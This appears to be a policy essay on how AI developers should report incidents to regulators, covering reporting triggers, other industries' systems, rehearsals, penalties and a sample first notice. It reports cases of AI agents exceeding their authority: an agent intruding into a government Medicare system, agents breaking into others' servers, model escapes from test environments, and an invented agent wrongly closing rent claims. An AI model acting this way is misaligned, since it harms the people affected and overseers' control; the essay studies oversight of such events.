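The proposals are most detailed about the trigger and the first notice. None specifies how often updates should follow or how much warning each side should give the other before speaking publicly, although several of the worst failures in the Cruise and Medicare cases came after the first message.

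### Choosing a trigger

Ortega proposes that the developer of a new model write a *national security case* before release. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model doesn't pose a serious threat. After release, the developer would have to report any event that weakens a claim in the case. Suppose the developer claims that the model can't meaningfully help someone without hacking expertise to attack a power grid. If the developer then finds that such a user has received this help, it would have to report this even if no attack happens.

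Ortega thinks the OECD's hazard test, whether an event could plausibly lead to harm, is too hard to apply quickly, because there may be nobody on duty who knows the relevant field, such as water systems. A written claim gives staff something to check the event against.

A developer could reduce its duties under this system by claiming less. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case and require some broad claims, such as "the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk". But deciding whether an event weakens such a broad claim takes the same kind of judgement as the OECD's test. The proposal also covers only publicly released systems, though Ortega notes that developers could write cases for internal use too. As it stands, it would not have covered the Medicare intrusion, because OpenAI never meant to release the model involved.

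The Frontier Model Forum would use voluntary channels for near misses and unusual signals. It asks governments not to let participation in those channels trigger reporting duties, because companies would share less if it did. This exemption is sensible when an engineer has only an unconfirmed suspicion, but it could also let a company mention a serious intrusion in a voluntary channel and never report it to the government. A law could protect what a company says in these channels while still requiring it to report the intrusion.

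Gomez and colleagues went further than these proposals by using real incidents to test triggers for an international response. They chose eight criteria from 27 candidate questions, which came from AI rules and from fields such as health and finance. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, and whether containing it requires several countries. Three kinds of event call for immediate escalation, even without proof of harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control.

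The researchers then applied the criteria to ten incidents one at a time, checking what evidence was available at each point and changing some facts to see when the result changed. Five incidents qualified for escalation, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and three did not qualify for any international response.

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe incidents, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. They were harder to apply to incidents made up of many small harms. At its peak, xAI's Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people an hour. One image might score only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, so a regulator that assessed each image separately would never escalate the incident. Gomez and colleagues grouped the images by their common cause, as an EU rule for banks requires for related computer failures. California's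 law has no provision for this kind of grouping.

They found no good trigger for ongoing harm. By OpenAI's estimate, around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, so a trigger based on the presence of harm would always be on. They suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses, so that a sudden rise after a model update would count as an incident. This would require agreed categories and continuous data.

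This test is useful but small. The same team designed and applied the criteria, and it acknowledges that other assessors might have judged some incidents differently. It also reports that the Grok images and the psychological harm both qualified for escalation on severity although neither reached the "severe" level in any single category of its numerical scale, so judgement seems to have decided at least those two cases.

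The criteria exclude incidents that AI didn't cause, which is reasonable for international escalation. They therefore screened out a case in which OpenAI allegedly didn't alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. Local police would still have wanted to know about those conversations, so developers need a separate rule for deciding when to alert the police.

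### Reporting systems in nine other industries

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared American reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They picked industries with well-established systems and used earlier research to identify seven design choices, such as who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards. They then classified selected systems by those choices.

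Wei and Heim found that few incident reporting systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible, because the two aims call for opposite designs. A company won't volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. They think governments may need a separate system for each aim.

NASA runs aviation's confidential and largely non-punitive reporting system but doesn't regulate airlines. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Railways copied the design, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of 800 American railroad companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective.

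AI may turn out more like rail, because developers compete hard and guard technical details, and the industry has almost no trade unions, which help run another of aviation's voluntary programmes. But only a few companies build the most capable models, so a regulator would have far fewer companies to persuade.

The review also includes some evidence that compulsory reporting works. Kesari (2023) found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. The wording of the laws mattered, because some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about breaches. A developer's lawyers could find a similar gap in an AI law that covers "loss of control" without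 defining it.

For severe AI incidents, Wei and Heim suggest a prompt first report that the company can amend later. They don't specify how often, because they left operational detail out of their study. They also didn't weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits, and their examples are all American. They warn about duplication, noting that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of which overlap.

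### Contents and recipients

In Ortega's protocol, the developer's first notice is short and describes what led up to the incident, its effects and the developer's response. The developer can telephone or send a form to a mailbox monitored at all hours. Both sides name points of contact beforehand.

In Ortega's invented example, a developer discovers that someone has used its model to prepare deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid company. Six hours later it calls the agency, which warns the grid company and passes the culprit's details to the police. The agency waits until day 20, after the danger has passed, to start investigating the cause. It can then require this developer and others to improve their safeguards.

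With a single agency to call, a developer doesn't have to find the right contact at every organisation its model might affect. In the Medicare case, such an agency would probably have known how to reach Services Australia's operations centre. But in Ortega's example the grid company hears nothing for six hours, during which an employee could open one of the emails. A developer that knows who is in danger should call them directly, then the agency.

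Arnold and Llerena list questions that a full report should answer, including how hard it was for the model to get out of its test environment, what instructions and incentives it had, how long the company took to notice, and how much effort the company needed to regain control. They also ask whether any harm is continuing. The first notice should answer that question, but most of the others can wait for the full report.

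Arnold and Llerena also worry that reports will go to an office that can't use them. Some state laws limit how far officials can share companies' assessments of the models they use internally, even though the federal government would probably lead the response to a national security threat. They would let officials share reports with whoever can act on them, including close allies, as long as the contents can be kept confidential.

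OpenAI's framework describes the steps in a different order. Staff assess the incident, contain it and look for its root cause, then consider whether the law requires a report or whether other contact is advisable. If a report is due, they gather information for it "from the investigation and remediation phase". The steps could overlap, but an employee who followed them in order would investigate first and notify later. OpenAI did roughly this in the Medicare case, which began three weeks after it published the framework. The framework didn't necessarily cause the delay, but it should put notification earlier, because OpenAI has since promised to give notice before it understands an incident.

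### Rehearsals

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with private companies in June 2024. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented emergency. More than 50 experts from agencies and companies took part in the four-hour exercise at a Microsoft building in Virginia, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*.

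A second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA says about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. The finished playbook, published in January 2025, guides companies that want to share AI-related cybersecurity information with the agency. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes this sharing as voluntary.

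An executive at Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part in the first exercise in 2024, said it simulated "the compromise of a critical AI system". In the incidents of 2026, AI agents were usually the intruders. When a company's agent breaks into someone else's server, the company has to tell a victim that may not have noticed, whereas a company whose own AI system is under attack already knows it needs help. The first exercise apparently gave nobody practice at notifying such a victim.

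By October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were rehearsing what they would do if an AI system disrupted banks, telecommunications, power or water, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relays a report by Axios. Some scenarios cover how to educate Congress afterwards. These private exercises can show whether an engineer's warning reaches the chief executive, but a company can't test on its own whether a regulator will answer a call.

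Professional exercise facilitators warn that many exercises achieve little. One security researcher told Hurley, in *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, that participants without a clear aim end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". The article recommends choosing measures of success beforehand, such as response time, and adding realistic obstacles, such as one facilitator's scenario in which the chief information officer is stuck in a lift.

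For developers and regulators, good measures would include how long it takes for someone who can act on a notice to read it, and whether a correction reaches everyone who received the original. An easy test would be to send an unannounced practice notice at 02:42 on a weekday, the time OpenAI's email reached Services Australia. This would have exposed the mailbox problem in a day and a half, when no real incident depended on the notice.

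Exercises are a poor test of how quickly companies detect incidents or how honestly they report them. Most begin with an announcement that something has gone wrong, but noticing the intrusion may have been the slowest step in the Medicare case. Participants also risk nothing by reporting an invented incident. A company that calls the regulator within ten minutes in an exercise might take weeks when the call could lead to a lawsuit.

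### The dispute over punishment

Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, wants policy above all to encourage rapid disclosure and joint repair, Buie-Moltz reports in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. He thinks the worst outcome would be for companies to hide problems because they fear that a report will automatically bring punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker puts more weight on consequences. He compares AI incidents to product recalls, in which a company may know of a defect that customers and regulators can't see. Companies then need both reasons to disclose the defect and credible consequences if they fail to act.

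Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that expanding existing laws would be a more durable solution. OpenAI has admitted some incidents only after outsiders exposed them, which supports his view. Gomez and colleagues add that developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger before it causes harm, but have the least incentive to report it.

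Laseter objects to penalties that follow automatically from a report, while Johnston objects to letting companies stay silent. A law could address both objections by requiring notice, treating prompt reports leniently and punishing concealment. This is also roughly the approach that the economic models support.

Wei and Heim's review offers some support for both halves of such a law. They conclude that penalties for failing to report may work in compulsory systems. They also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports for use in court, though this is only a stated intention. They note that companies afraid of lawsuits sometimes keep fewer records, so leniency should depend on the developer having preserved its logs.

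Shutdowns are harder to reconcile with openness. Two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give federal officials emergency authority to intervene in certain powerful AI systems. Officials have to be able to stop a dangerous agent that is still running, even if that makes the next company slower to call them. They could reduce this effect by stopping only the version involved and letting it run again once the developer has fixed the fault.

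### A sample first notice

The notice below is for the housing case, and all its facts are invented. The last column shows which elements come from a source and which are illustrative.

| Part | Text of the notice | Origin of the element |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | First notice, provisional. Tuesday, 11:00. To the duty desks of the housing agency and the national AI regulator. | Telling several authorities at once: Kwon's testimony in Australia |
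| Events | Known: since an update at 02:00, our agent has been closing rent claims instead of flagging them. Our monitor raised an alert at 09:30. | Ortega |
| Effects | Estimated: about 900 closed claims, probably between 800 and 1,000. | Ortega; the range follows the experiments on uncertainty |
| Not known | Whether anyone at the agency authorised the closures. We think it about 70% likely that nobody did. Whether the other forty cities have the same problem. | Listing gaps: the European code. Giving a probability: the road-salting experiment |
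| Being done | We paused automatic closing in the agency's account at 10:55. We will send the claim numbers by 11:30. We are checking the other cities. | Ortega |
| Suggested action | Hold any payment or letter that depends on these claims. | The European code |
| Questions | Agency: did anyone authorise this, and is anything due today that depends on these claims? Regulator: have other cities complained? | Illustrative |
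| Contact | Name and direct number of the incident lead, and of a deputy. One of them will answer at any hour. | Ortega |
| Next update | 12:00, even if nothing has changed. | Illustrative |
| Publicity | You may pass this to any public body that needs it. Please don't publish it. We will call you two hours before any public statement, and ask you to do the same. | Illustrative |

The question about what is due today is probably the most valuable line because it would reveal the 18:00 payment file, but none of the four proposals has the developer ask the recipient anything.

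The developer paused the closures without waiting for permission because the agency can easily reverse the pause. It left the closed claims alone because reopening them could send money to people who aren't entitled to it, and that decision belongs to the agency. The notice includes no cause or apology. The company's lawyers could approve the blank form months in advance, so the engineer only has to fill it in.

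### Updates and public statements

Updates can become less frequent as the incident settles. The stages and intervals here are illustrative.

| Stage | Begins when | Updates | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The developer sends the first notice | Every hour | Tuesday, 11:00 |
| Contained | Both sides agree that the harm has stopped spreading | Twice a day | Tuesday, 17:00, once the agency has held back its payment file |
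| Recovering | Both sides have a full list of those affected | Daily | Thursday |
| Closing | The agency has put the harm right and only the cause is uncertain | Weekly, until the final report | The following Tuesday |

The developer should report at once, without waiting for the next update, if the incident gets worse, if its agent does something the developer can't explain, or if an earlier message was wrong. The first two triggers come from the American nuclear rule. The third is an illustrative addition, and corrections should go to everyone who received the mistaken message. New harm would return the incident to hourly updates.

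Hourly messages could distract the people fixing the problem, so somebody else should write them. "No change since 13:00" is a sufficient update, and the recipient can ask for fewer messages. This schedule would be impractical if an incident affected a hundred organisations, as OpenAI's did. The developer could then keep a running log for each of them to consult and telephone only those still in danger.

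The authority should also have a duty to respond. For example, a rule could require it to acknowledge the first notice within 30 minutes, and require a developer that heard nothing to call the next person on the list. Under this rule, OpenAI would have learned early in the morning in the Medicare case that nobody had read its email.

Before making a public statement, each side would tell the other what it plans to say, without asking for approval. The notice could be two hours while updates are hourly and one working day after that. These figures are illustrative as well, though OpenAI has given Australian officials a day's notice of ordinary company announcements. If people are in immediate danger, either side would warn them straight away and call the other side at the same time. If a reporter already has the story, there may be time for only 15 minutes' notice.

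Promising the developer two hours' notice is only a small burden on the housing agency, though a minister may dislike promising a company notice of anything. If the agency wants to tell tenants at 17:00 that their rent money will be a day late, it has to ring the developer by 15:00. The developer can then correct the agency if it is about to wrongly blame a cyberattack.
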